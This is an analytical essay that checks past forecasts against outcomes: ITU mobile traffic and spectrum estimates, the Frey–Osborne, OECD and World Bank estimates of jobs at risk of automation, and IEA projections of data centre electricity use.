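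Seven years later, in 2022, a speaker at an ITU seminar still said that 97 billion devices were "expected to be online by 2030", according to eTrade for all's *WRS-22*. By then anyone could have checked the same forecast's figure for 2020. The 97 billion had also come to mean all online devices, not just machines with a mobile connection. Even with that broader meaning, it looks about double what it should be, since Ericsson expects 47 billion connected devices in 2031, including those on Wi-Fi and other short-range links.

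### The estimates from Ericsson and Nokia

Ericsson gave the ITU scenarios of 10, 15 and 20 billion mobile subscriptions around 2025. The highest assumed that every device that needed to communicate would do so. The lowest was 14% above the actual total of 8.8 billion, which excludes machines. Including the 4.5 billion machines brings the total to 13.3 billion, which is within the range, so the forecast's accuracy depends on whether Ericsson meant to count machines.

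Ericsson said its traffic figures were a scenario and not a forecast, but its main assumption can still be checked. The average smartphone used 0.6 GB a month in 2013, and Ericsson assumed that growth in data per device would slow gradually from 30% a year to 15% by 2030. If growth had slowed evenly, the average smartphone would have used about 9 GB a month in 2025, about 60% less than the actual average of 22 GB.

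Nokia's model multiplies three factors over the twenty years from 2010 to 2030:

traffic growth = growth in subscriptions × growth in the broadband share × growth in data per subscription

In both forecasts, the broadband share rises tenfold, to 100%, and data per subscription grows by 25% a year, or 87 times over twenty years. Subscriptions grow by 5% a year in the lower forecast (2.7 times over the period) and 15% in the upper one (16 times). Multiplying the three factors gives total growth of about 2,300 times in the lower forecast and 14,000 times in the upper one.

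Nokia's lower forecast gives about 590 EB a month in 2030 when applied to the 256 PB a month in China's data for 2010. Ericsson's current figures imply about 450 EB for 2030. For 2025, Nokia's lower forecast gives 120 to 150 EB, depending on the shape of the S-curve for the broadband share, and actual traffic without fixed wireless was 146 EB. It is still the best long-range forecast in the report, although two errors partly cancelled out. Subscriptions grew more slowly than Nokia assumed, at 3.4% a year, and data per subscription grew faster.

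The upper forecast, which includes machines, is about 3,600 EB in 2030. It implies 87 billion subscriptions, close to the number of machines in China, and assumes each machine uses as much data as a phone, although a smart meter sends only a few readings a day.

| Forecast in Report M.2370 | Year | Forecast | Outcome or current expectation | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, China (EB a month) | 2025 | 607 | 203 | 3.0 | +1.10 |
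| Traffic, China | 2030 | 5,016 | about 450, expected | 11 | +2.4 |
| Traffic, Nokia lower | 2030 | about 590 | about 450, expected | 1.3 | +0.3 |
| Traffic, Nokia upper | 2030 | about 3,600 | about 450, expected | 8 | +2.1 |
| Subscriptions, China (billion) | 2025 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 | +0.45 |
| Subscriptions, Ericsson lowest | 2025 | 10 | 8.8 | 1.1 | +0.13 |
| Machines, China (billion) | 2020 | 7 | about 1.7 | 4 | +1.4 |
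| Machines, China | 2030 | 97 | about 7, expected | 14 | +2.6 |

The ITU concluded that traffic would grow by between 10 and 100 times from 2020 to 2030, or 26% to 58% a year, without choosing between the three estimates. This fairly reflected the disagreement among them. China's estimate is 80 times and Nokia's are 26 and 70, so the low end probably came from Ericsson. Ericsson now forecasts growth of about eight times, so the outcome will probably fall just below the ITU's range.

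### Who supplied the numbers

Ericsson and Nokia sell the equipment that operators must buy to use a new band, so both gain when governments release more spectrum. China's government had an interest too, because two of the two companies' largest competitors, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese.

The highest forecast came from China, while the lower forecasts from the manufacturers Nokia and Ericsson were close to the outcome. If commercial interest had inflated the figures, the manufacturers' forecasts should have been the highest. Similarly, the UMTS Forum wanted more spectrum for 3G networks but forecast too few users. The methods explain the errors better than the motives do. China extended a fitted curve, while Nokia and Ericsson broke traffic down into quantities that a reader can check separately.

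Interests probably matter more in deciding who does the forecasting. The ITU's *Proposal on the new Report of IMT market and traffic forecast* (2022), which covers 2030 to 2040, came from Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung and ZTE, all of which sell equipment, phones or chips for mobile networks. Ericsson is also the main source for actual traffic, and regulators such as ComCom rely on its counts. If Ericsson overstates traffic, China's forecast was even further off than it appears.

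### From traffic to megahertz

The 2014 report explains how the ITU converts traffic into spectrum. The calculation has nine steps. Like the UMTS Forum's engineers in 1999, the ITU's engineers build up the traffic from the density of users and their habits. They divide it between large cells, small cells and Wi-Fi, sending as much as possible to small cells. Then they work out the capacity each cell needs so that no more than 1% of calls fail to get through and data packets wait no more than 20 milliseconds on average. The central calculation is

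spectrum needed = traffic per square kilometre × area of a cell ÷ spectral efficiency

Suppose the people in a city centre need 10 gigabits per second per square kilometre at the busiest time. The ITU assumes that a large cell there covers 0.1 square kilometres and that newer networks have a spectral efficiency of 4, meaning that a cell carries 4 bits per second on each hertz of spectrum. Each cell must then carry 1 gigabit per second, which takes 250 MHz. If the operator builds twice as many masts, each cell covers half the area and needs only 125 MHz. Spectrum is one of several ways to carry more traffic, so the amount required depends on assumptions about how much the others will contribute.

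To estimate traffic in 2020, the ITU turned to the forecasts in its 2011 report. Most of them stopped in 2015, and the only one that reached 2020 showed traffic growing 33-fold over 2010. The engineers extended the highest and lowest forecasts with a quadratic curve, which gave growth of 25 to 100 times. A cubic curve gave 40 to 170 times, and a quartic curve gave 80 to 240 times. They kept the quadratic range because it was conservative, chose growth factors of 44 and 80 from within it, and set the model's inputs to match.

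The resulting requirement was 1,340 to 1,960 MHz in 2020. The higher case had 82% more traffic than the lower one but needed only 46% more spectrum.

Mobile data traffic exceeded the ITU's entire forecast range, reaching about 120 times its 2010 level by mid-2019 and probably about 200 times by the end of 2020. The ITU had raised its inputs because it believed that forecasts made before the 2007 radio conference might have been too low, but the raised inputs were also too low. A forecast China made two years later was about right for 2020 but far too high for the years after that.

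If the conversion from traffic to spectrum had been sound, operators in 2020 would have needed much more than 1,960 MHz, but most of them probably had less than 1,340 MHz. In 2015 the ITU noted that many countries had not fully released the bands that earlier conferences had chosen for mobile networks. Operators coped by adding cells, installing better radios and leaving much of the traffic to Wi-Fi, so the model seems to have underestimated these alternatives. The starting volumes may also have been wrong, because the ITU took them from a 2006 study rather than from measurements of 2010 traffic.

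The ITU published some of the criticism itself. It warned that its figures for spectral efficiency were unlikely to be reached in practice, which would make the calculated spectrum requirement too low. It said that no country could use the method for its own needs without replacing every global input with a national one. It also had "no reliable statistics" on mobile networks' use of the spectrum they already had, so nobody could check the method against past use before forecasting with it.

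### What the conferences did with the forecasts

A preparatory text for the 2015 conference, published by Thailand's regulator NBTC, repeats the range of 1,340 to 1,960 MHz and attributes its two ends to differences between countries. The range left out the much larger uncertainty about traffic, though delegates could easily have read it as a margin of error. The conference added bands around 1.4 and 3.5 gigahertz (GHz) in most of the world.

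ITU engineers estimating how much spectrum 5G would need treated the traffic method as one of several. According to ITU documents from that work, some approaches are more sensitive than others to the chosen inputs, and the inputs must change if Wi-Fi or similar technologies take over some uses. In 2019 the World Radiocommunication Conference identified 17.25 GHz of spectrum above 24 GHz for mobile networks, about nine times what they had before.

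The same conference ordered studies of more bands for the 2023 conference. Its Resolution 245 (in IARU's *Agenda Item 1 2 and resolution 245*, 2021) refers to Report M.2370's traffic estimates for 2020 to 2030. The IARU represents amateur radio operators, who use some of these frequencies, as does radar. The resolution does not depend on 5,016 EB or any other single number, but by 2019 delegates could have compared the estimates with several years of slowing traffic growth.

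The ITU has not withdrawn either report. Its 2023 framework for 6G still lists M.2370 as a related document, and in April 2026 its website still described the 2014 spectrum report as in force. M.2370's forecast for 2030 is about eleven times what Ericsson now expects.

### Peaks and lead times

Defenders of generous forecasts reply that networks must cope with the busiest hour in the busiest place. Ericsson's *Mobile data traffic outlook* warns against using a region's average monthly growth to estimate how fast daily peaks grow in a local area, and says that demand in dense city districts can be up to 1,000 times that in rural areas. The ITU made a similar point in 2015. City centres already had so many masts that operators struggled to find sites for new ones, so adding masts was a limited alternative to using more spectrum.

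This is a good reason to plan for more than average demand. It is also a reason to plan spectrum using forecasts of peak traffic in places like the busiest street in Beijing, rather than worldwide exabytes, since a global total gives no information about traffic there.

China did try to make such a forecast for Xidan, a shopping district in Beijing with up to 25,000 mobile users per square kilometre in the busy hour. It expected traffic there to grow 154-fold from 2020 to 2030. But it took the data per user from its national forecast, so the error in that forecast carried over to the local one. For Shanghai, it extended an exponential curve and forecast 125-fold growth over the decade, or 62% a year. Shanghai's traffic had grown by 21% in 2013, the last year in the data.

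The second reply is that a forecast made in 2015 for 2025 was not premature, given how long spectrum can take to come into use. Resolution 245 recognizes a lead time between allocating a band and deploying systems in it, and states that networks need wide, continuous blocks of spectrum in good time. The 2000 conference in Istanbul chose the 2.6 GHz band for 3G, and Indonesia is only now preparing to auction it.

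But much of the delay comes after the conferences, when governments clear and license the bands and operators install equipment. Outside mainland China, operators have upgraded only about 35% of their sites to mid-band 5G, according to Ericsson, so many operators could add capacity without new bands. Allocating too much spectrum is also cheaper than building too many power stations, because countries do not have to license the bands that a conference identifies, though radar, satellite and amateur users may have to share or move. As with electricity, the margin for peaks and delays should be reported separately from expected demand, but the 2014 report gives a single range that does not separate the two.

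The next conference, in 2027, will consider about 2.2 GHz of spectrum in three bands (4.4 to 4.8 GHz, 7.125 to 8.4 GHz and 14.8 to 15.35 GHz), according to slides from Nokia (2024). Traffic grew by 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and Ericsson expects growth to slow to 14% by 2031. Ericsson's recent forecasts have been slightly too low, so delegates have no reason to assume that growth is about to stop.

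Ericsson now points to AI as a source of future demand, particularly for the uplink, the traffic that phones send. At one unnamed operator, generative AI rose from 0.06% to 0.31% of mobile traffic in 18 months, and about 30% of that traffic was uplink, compared with 10% normally. Ericsson cautions that other operators may not see the same growth. Extending the fivefold rise for three more periods of 18 months would put AI at 39% of the operator's traffic by 2031, but this projection, like the one of 97 billion machines, starts from a very small base.

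## Jobs at risk of automation, 2013 to 2026

Between 2013 and 2018, economists published four well-known estimates of the share of jobs that machines could do, ranging from 9% to two-thirds. None had a firm date, so they are harder to score than a forecast of mobile traffic. They also weren't independent, because all four drew on labels that researchers in Oxford had assigned by hand to the same 70 occupations.

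### Seventy labels, four estimates

The labels come from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Frey, an economist, and Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, worked with other machine-learning researchers to label 70 US occupations, choosing those whose labels they felt surest about. They read each occupation's description in O*NET, a US government database of what workers do. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that the best computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1.

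They then had to score another 632 occupations. For each one they took nine O*NET ratings of things they thought machines did badly, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, having original ideas and persuading people. A statistical model learned how the ratings went with the labels and gave each occupation a number f, which a standard formula turned into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

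An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high risk if its probability was at least 70%, and they counted all its workers as high risk. Those occupations accounted for 47% of US jobs in 2010. Frey and Osborne described the jobs as "potentially automatable" over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

To check the model, they hid half the labels and had it predict them. About 89% of the time, it gave a higher score to an occupation labelled automatable than to one labelled non-automatable. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but not that the labels were correct.

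Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found several problems with Frey and Osborne's method. The 70% cut-off is arbitrary, and the share of jobs at high risk rises to 64% with a cut-off of 50% and falls to 31% with a cut-off of 90%. The model also gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that need more dexterity, which Frey and Osborne had named as an obstacle to it. The panel had labelled accountants as fully automatable, although much of their work is interpreting records and interviewing staff.

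In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the OECD's first alternative, Arntz and colleagues argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that most high-risk occupations include tasks that are hard to automate. They related Frey and Osborne's probabilities to the tasks that workers reported in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, and scored each worker separately. They estimated that an average of 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. In 2018, Nedelkoska and Quintini made a new estimate for the OECD with 32 countries and a different model, and put the share at 14% overall and 10% in the United States.

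For its 2016 report on digital dividends, the World Bank applied Frey and Osborne's scores to 40 developing countries and concluded that machines could technically do two-thirds of the jobs there, though low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect. This use of the scores assumes that a clerk in Addis Ababa does the same work as a clerk in Ohio. The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) warns in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) that tasks under the same job title can vary widely between countries.

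| Estimate | What was scored | Where | Share of jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Occupations | United States | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Individual workers | 21 OECD countries | 9% |
| World Bank, 2016 | Occupations | 40 developing countries | about 67% |
| OECD, 2018 | Individual workers | 32 countries | 14% |

### Counting truck drivers

The number of jobs counted as high risk can depend heavily on whether economists score occupations or individual workers. Suppose 400 of 1,000 truck drivers drive between depots on motorways, and their jobs have a 90% probability of being automatable. The other 600 also unload goods and deal with customers, and their probability is 65%. The average is 75%, so an economist who scores the occupation counts all 1,000 drivers as high risk, while one who scores each worker counts 400.

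Scoring workers can also raise the total. If the 600 had a probability of 55%, the average would be 69%, so the first economist would count nobody and the second would still count 400.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, doubted that drivers differ this much. They pointed out that the OECD had published no figures on how risk varied within an occupation, and they argued that companies would simplify the work to suit the machine, as farmers did when the tractor arrived. They also objected that Arntz and colleagues had used workers' sex, education and income as predictors, which implies that a female taxi driver with a PhD is less at risk from self-driving cars than a male colleague without one. The 2018 study dropped those variables.

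Coelli and Borland, who criticize the 47% figure, agree that variation within occupations is probably not the main reason for the gap. The OECD's survey sorts workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between, say, one kind of clerk and another. This pulls scores towards the middle, so fewer pass a 70% cut-off. The OECD's 2018 figures fit this explanation, because another 32% of jobs had a probability of automation between 50% and 70%. At a 50% cut-off, the OECD's share would be 46% and Frey and Osborne's 64%, a much smaller gap than 14% against 47%, even allowing for the different countries.

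### The OECD checks its own estimate

The OECD checked its own work, whereas the IEA left most of the checking of its old scenarios to outsiders. Two OECD economists, Georgieff and Milanez, compared the automation risk of 38 occupations in 21 countries in 2012 with how employment in those occupations had changed by 2019. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarizes the results.

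Total employment grew in every country, by between 3.3% in Finland and 23.5% in Ireland. It grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and 18% in the safer half. Five of the six occupations that shrank were in the riskier half. The largest fall, 13.5%, was among clerical support workers such as filing clerks.

The OECD concluded that its estimates of automation risk had been "good predictors" of employment growth by occupation. The estimates got the broad order right, with some large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, at 50%, but their employment grew faster than that of any occupation except IT professionals. Employment of assemblers, who had the third-highest risk, also grew faster than average.

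The results are strong evidence against the fear that automation would cause mass unemployment within a few years. Employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more jobs at risk or in those that installed more robots, possibly because automation made goods cheaper and people bought more of them. But the results don't show whether the 14% estimate was right, because it had no deadline. They also don't rule out that some people lost jobs to machines, since total employment includes new jobs elsewhere. Some of the growth was recovery from the financial crisis.

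Some workers became less secure in their jobs. For every ten extra points of automation risk, the average time workers had been in their jobs fell by about a month over the seven years, after adjusting for age. Workers with little education were concentrated in the riskier occupations, and increasingly so. Their employment rate kept pace with everyone else's mainly because their numbers fell as older workers retired and younger ones stayed in school longer.

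The OECD's check lacks a baseline. The obvious one is the idea, which economists had held since at least 2003, that computers replace routine work. Coelli and Borland compared how well this idea and Frey and Osborne's scores explained US employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, though the number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne had rated high risk, nearly doubled. The scores alone explained about 2% of the variation in growth between occupations, while sorting occupations into four types, by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual, explained about 8%. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for the four types, the scores' additional contribution was not statistically significant.

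By this standard, the 2013 scores predicted no better than economists already could. The OECD's scores may do better, but its brief does not compare them with the simpler rule.

### AI exposure before ChatGPT

Georgieff and Hyee (2021) did a similar test for AI in *Artificial intelligence and employment*. They scored occupations by how much the work depends on abilities in which AI progressed between 2010 and 2015, and compared the scores with employment in 23 OECD countries from 2012 to 2019. Business professionals and managers had the highest exposure scores, and cleaners had the lowest.

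Georgieff and Hyee found no clear relationship overall between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment growth. In occupations where people use computers a lot, greater exposure was associated with faster employment growth. Where people use computers little, it was associated with a fall in average hours, though the evidence for this was weaker. They suggest that workers with good digital skills can use AI to do more valuable work, and that others can't.

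This was a weak test, because employers were barely using AI yet. In 2019 only 0.24% of US job advertisements asked for AI skills. Hyee's *Technological change and the labour market* reviews other studies of the period, most of which also found little or no effect on employment, and warns that AI adoption was low at the time.

Two OECD measures of the same labour markets gave opposite results for workers with little education and highly educated workers. The older measure put 74% of workers with little education in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, compared with 13% of the highly educated. The AI measure put 16% of workers with little education in the half more exposed to AI, compared with 82% of the highly educated.

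The ILO found the same reversal when it compared seven published measures. Frey and Osborne's scores correlate with wages at −0.56, so low-paid jobs look most at risk. Two newer measures built around AI correlate with wages at +0.54 and +0.42. In 2013, Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to replace people in creative and social work within a decade or two, and they noted that chatbots had never convinced the judges of an annual contest that they were human. The ILO concludes that experts at the time underestimated generative AI, which writes text and makes images.

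Within ten years, machines could do more writing and analysis than the 2013 scores implied. Critics of the scores also underestimated what machines would be able to do. Coelli and Borland objected to the score for accountants because they thought AI would not interpret information, but newer measures rank finance among the most exposed fields.

### Estimates for generative AI

Researchers now often ask a language model to rate the tasks in each job. In one influential version, the test was whether the model could do a task as well as a person in half the time. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a lower threshold, a time saving of at least 25%. It finds that nearly all UK jobs had some exposure by 2023/24 but only a minority were heavily affected. The choice of threshold matters as much as the 70% cut-off did in 2013. The ILO warns that models may overrate their own abilities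 and that few researchers check whether different models agree.

The OECD's latest attempt, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), rates current AI on nine kinds of ability, including language, social and physical skills, and measures how far AI falls short of what each occupation needs. The gap is smallest for routine office work and widest for jobs that involve judgement, dealing with people and taking responsibility. The measure is meant to help with planning over the next five to ten years. It doesn't produce a percentage of jobs at risk, and unlike such a percentage, it can be updated and checked as AI improves.

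Other organizations still publish estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the highest in 2024. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), by the ILO and the World Bank, covers 135 countries, and People Matters reports its main figures. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) separates exposed jobs that AI might replace from those it might make more productive, according to Himal Press's *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* (2026).

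| Estimate | Rich countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, 2024: exposed to AI | about 60% | about 40% (emerging), 26% (low-income) |
| ILO and World Bank, 2026: exposed to generative AI | 30–32% | about 15% (low-income) |
| World Bank, 2026: at risk of automation by generative AI | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| World Bank, 2026: productivity could rise meaningfully | 18.7% | 16.2% |

The World Bank's two figures for rich countries add up to about 33%, close to the ILO paper's 30–32%. This agreement is not strong evidence, because the Bank worked on both estimates.

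In 2016 the World Bank put the share of jobs at risk in developing countries at two-thirds, and ten years later its figure was 4.5%. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, because the first covered every kind of computer and robot and the second only generative AI. Poor countries seemed to have the most jobs at risk in 2016 and now have the fewest, because fewer of their people work in offices. But *Disruption without Dividend?* adds that poor internet access may keep workers in these countries from benefiting from generative AI while leaving some of them at risk of being replaced.

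### Tests since ChatGPT

So far the employment data show no large effect from automation. OECD (2026) reported a record 670 million people in work across its member countries in May 2026, with unemployment at 4.9%. It expected employment to grow by 0.3% in 2026 and 0.6% in 2027. Job losses limited to a few occupations would not be visible in these totals.

Many people expect AI to affect young graduates first, and their unemployment has been rising relative to that of other workers. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) attributes this to weak hiring, which first hits people on fixed-term contracts and those with little experience. It found no evidence that AI is to blame, because the trend began before ChatGPT. The timing is good evidence that AI didn't start the problem, but it doesn't rule out that AI has since made it worse. Testing that would require comparing young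 people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after 2022.

Studies of who changed jobs are more informative than employment totals. In a paper for IZA, a German labour research institute, Winkler and colleagues (2024) found that AI had led workers to spend less time on tasks such as gathering information and more on monitoring processes. Few workers were displaced, but many switched jobs, often to less exposed industries. Low-skilled workers lost some pay, while skilled workers who stayed gained. Electron Libre's *According to the OECD, AI does not destroy jobs* similarly reports, from the OECD's 2026 employment outlook, that total employment kept rising in the regions most exposed to digital technology. That finding covers digital technology in general, not only AI, and the regions best prepared for it were probably doing well anyway.

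These results suggest that exposure scores give some indication of whose work will change, but much less of whose job will disappear. The results are also early, since employers have had generative AI for only four years. Current systems are far better than those of 2022.

### How "could" became "will"

Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they also described their probabilities as a rough timeline and wrote that most workers in transport and logistics, and the bulk of office support staff, were likely to be replaced in a first wave, so readers had some reason to take the paper as a forecast.

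Frey and Osborne have since described their study inconsistently. In 2018 they wrote that "our study wasn't even a prediction". In 2019 *Robot-proof*, from the Oxford Martin School, where Frey runs his research program, called it "a startling prediction". About a year later Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Both men revisited the question after ChatGPT appeared, and Meyer (2023) took the title of *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology* from their conclusion.

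Press coverage also inflated the OECD's estimates. A 2018 press article reposted by the Center for Jobs reported that 210 million jobs were at risk in the 32 countries of the OECD study. But the 14% of jobs that the study put at high risk would be only 94 million even across today's whole OECD, which has 670 million jobs. The article must have also counted the 32% of jobs with a risk between 50% and 70%, which the OECD expected to change a great deal but not to disappear.

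News reports on generative AI have continued to treat exposure to the technology as a risk of job loss. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) opened by saying that the Philippines had the most "jobs at risk" in Southeast Asia, 27.2% of the workforce or 12.7 million people, and gave the ILO's warning that exposure need not mean unemployment lower down. TechCentral.ie's *AI threatens jobs mainly in wealthy countries, World Bank report shows* (2026) presented the World Bank's 14.2% figure as vulnerability to job losses. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD said that its new measure did not predict automation or job losses, but Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* presented it as showing who now faces "the most immediate displacement risk".

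The organizations share the blame with journalists, because "at risk of automation" is their own phrase and "risk" ordinarily means the chance that something will happen. An organization that means "a machine could do most of these tasks" could write that instead, though it would get less press coverage.

### Training people for the wrong risk

These estimates have also influenced the advice governments receive on training. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be* reports that the main predictions of job losses in Australia rested directly on Frey and Osborne's scores and led to calls for a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen. The OECD used its 2021 check to recommend retraining for low-skilled workers and skills forecasts that take account of automation. In a text on the OECD's work, the Council of Europe's parliamentary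 assembly (PACE) cited the risk to clerical jobs, which women disproportionately hold, and welcomed the AI literacy framework that the OECD and the European Commission are developing for schools.

The ILO's brief says that exposure measures help to set priorities for spending on reskilling, but also that they "cannot be interpreted as predictions" of reskilling needs. Both statements can be true if the measures only help a government decide where to look for those needs, and not how many people to train or when.

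Automation risk scores can also point in the wrong direction. A ministry that trusted the 2013 scores would have moved people out of low-paid manual and service work and into writing and analysis jobs, which rank among the most exposed on newer measures. A student who began a four-year degree on that advice in 2018 would have graduated in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

Evidence on what employers are doing, such as the OECD's list of occupations that shrank, would help more than exposure estimates alone. An ILO (2026) brief on Southeast Asia presents exposure alongside data on how many workers and firms already use generative AI. An occupation with high exposure and fast adoption needs attention sooner than one where the technology could do the work but no employer has adopted it.

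## Data centres and AI, 2024 to 2026

The IEA's figures for data centres, which house the servers AI runs on, include a year and an amount of electricity, unlike the estimates of jobs at risk. The first was a forecast for 2026.

### The forecast for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA estimated that data centres had used 460 TWh of electricity in 2022. In *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*, the summary of its annual electricity report, it wrote that they could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, about as much as Japan uses in a year.

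The IEA's full report gave a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). The figure in the summary therefore came from the top of the range. Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* correctly described it as a worst case, but the IEA's summary said only that consumption "could reach" that level.

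The IEA's forecast figures for data centre electricity use include cryptocurrency mining, which it estimated at about 110 TWh in 2022 and expected to reach about 160 TWh in 2026. Its later figures exclude mining, so a fair comparison has to subtract mining from the forecast. Excluding mining, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. If their use grows by 14% to 17% in 2026, it will reach about 560 TWh.

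| January 2024 figure for 2026 | As published (TWh) | Without crypto (TWh) | Error against 560 TWh | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the range | 1,050 | 890 | +59% | +0.46 |
| Number in the summary | over 1,000 | over 840 | at least +50% | +0.41 |
| Base case | just over 800 | about 640 | +14% | +0.13 |
| Bottom of the range | 620 | 460 | −18% | −0.20 |

The range contains the likely outcome, and an error of 14% over four years is respectable for a forecast made soon after chatbots became popular. The base case looks worse when scored on growth, the measure the World Bank applied to its borrowers in 1972. It projected that data centres would add 290 TWh, but they will probably add about 210 TWh, which would mean it overestimated growth by 38%.

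Simple extrapolation would have been more accurate. Data centre consumption grew by an average of 12% a year from 2019 to 2024. At that rate, the 350 TWh consumed in 2022, excluding crypto, would reach 551 TWh in 2026, within 2% of the likely outcome. However, a forecaster in January 2024 could not have known the full average, because it includes growth in 2024.

### Three definitions and one growth rate

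In October 2024 the IEA gave a much lower figure for 2022 than its original 460 TWh. *World Energy Outlook 2024*, an article by the International Institute of Refrigeration, reports the new figure as 240 to 340 TWh, excluding crypto and data networks. Six months later the IEA put consumption in 2024 at 415 TWh. At 12% annual growth, that implies about 330 TWh for 2022, which is within the October range. Comparing the 415 TWh with the original 2022 figure would wrongly suggest that data centres' electricity use fell during a building boom.

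The regional figures changed even more. In January 2024 the IEA put American data centres at 200 TWh in 2022 and expected almost 260 TWh in 2026, S&P Global reported. *Energy demand from AI*, part of the IEA's April 2025 special report, projected that American consumption would rise by 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies only about 185 TWh in 2024. For the European Union, the 2024 report forecast 150 TWh in 2026. The 2025 report implies about 115 TWh for the whole of Europe in 2030, roughly a quarter less. Most of the change probably came from how the IEA counted existing data centres, since the projected growth rates had not fallen.

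At the same time, the IEA was raising its forecast of total American electricity demand. In February 2025, in *Entering the Age of Electricity*, it doubled its forecast of annual growth from 1% to about 2%, citing data centres as a major reason. This put 2026 demand about 100 TWh higher than forecast a year earlier. The IEA's mid-2026 update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, still forecasts growth of close to 2% in 2026, so the revision seems to have been right.

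The central projections look erratic as totals, but their growth rates have hardly changed.

| Published | Starting point (TWh) | Central projection (TWh) | Growth per year | Includes crypto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 460 in 2022 | just over 800 in 2026 | 15% | Yes |
| April 2025 | 415 in 2024 | 945 in 2030 | 15% | No |
| April 2026 | 485 in 2025 | 950 in 2030 | 14% | No |
| November 2026 | 485 in 2025 | about 1,000 in 2030 | 16% | No |

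The April 2026 figures come from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The November figure comes from the 2026 World Energy Outlook, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The last growth rate assumes that the IEA has not revised its figure for 2025. The previous Outlook, published in November 2025, also projected that demand would double by 2030, according to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2025*.

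The IEA's emphasis changed more than its numbers did. In autumn 2024, its *What the data centre and AI boom could mean* called the contribution of data centres to world demand growth "modest" beside electric cars, air conditioning and industry. That description still holds, as data centres added 70 TWh in 2025, about 8% of the growth in world electricity use. By November 2026 the IEA was warning that data centres were pushing grids towards their limits, according to JRJ (2026), a Chinese financial news site. Both statements are reasonable, because data centres cluster in a few places, such as Ireland, where they used more than 20% of all electricity in 2024.

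Other organizations' forecasts were further apart. In a May 2025 article, the IMF wrote that data centres could use 1,500 TWh in 2030, a figure it took from OPEC. Reaching that total from 485 TWh would require growth of 25% a year. A finance ministry using the IMF's figure and an energy ministry using the IEA's would have planned for totals more than 500 TWh apart.

### From chip shipments to electricity

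The IEA's model starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It adds each year's shipments to the stock, removes servers that their owners retire, and converts what is left into electricity:

electricity (TWh a year) = server capacity (GW) × utilization × overhead × 8.76

In the April 2026 projection, companies add about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030. The electricity those servers use depends on utilization, the average power they draw as a share of their maximum, and on overhead for cooling and other equipment. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 TWh, so with 60% utilization and overhead adding 30%, one year's additions use about 137 TWh. With 50% utilization, they use 114 TWh. Operators rarely publish utilization or overhead, and an error in either would affect every year of the projection.

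The formula does not count chatbot queries. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of data centres' electricity use. But generating video or having AI carry out a long series of steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. Greater efficiency lowers the total only if it leads companies to buy fewer chips, and so far they have bought more.

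The shipment figures come from industry forecasts, largely those of the market research firm Omdia. As with the UMTS Forum in 1999, an industry's own growth expectations have become an official estimate. This time, however, factory capacity limits shipments. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of memory, which the IEA expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Analysts it cites think memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year until then. Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines about five.

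These limits explain why the projection for 2030 rose by only 5 TWh between April 2025 and April 2026, although the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. They also explain why projected growth slows at AI-focused data centres, where electricity use grew by 50% in 2025. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), shows this use tripling by 2030, which is about 25% a year, while use at conventional centres rises by 40%. If electricity use at AI-focused centres kept growing by 50% a year, it alone would reach about 1,200 TWh in 2030.

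The IEA projects an immediate slowdown in data centre growth, as it did for solar power. This time it has identified physical bottlenecks and given dates for them, which makes the slowdown more credible for 2026 and 2027. The slowdown is less credible after 2027, because a new chip factory takes about two years to open and manufacturers are already building them. The IEA acknowledges that demand after 2030 could be higher than it projects.

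### The cases for 2035

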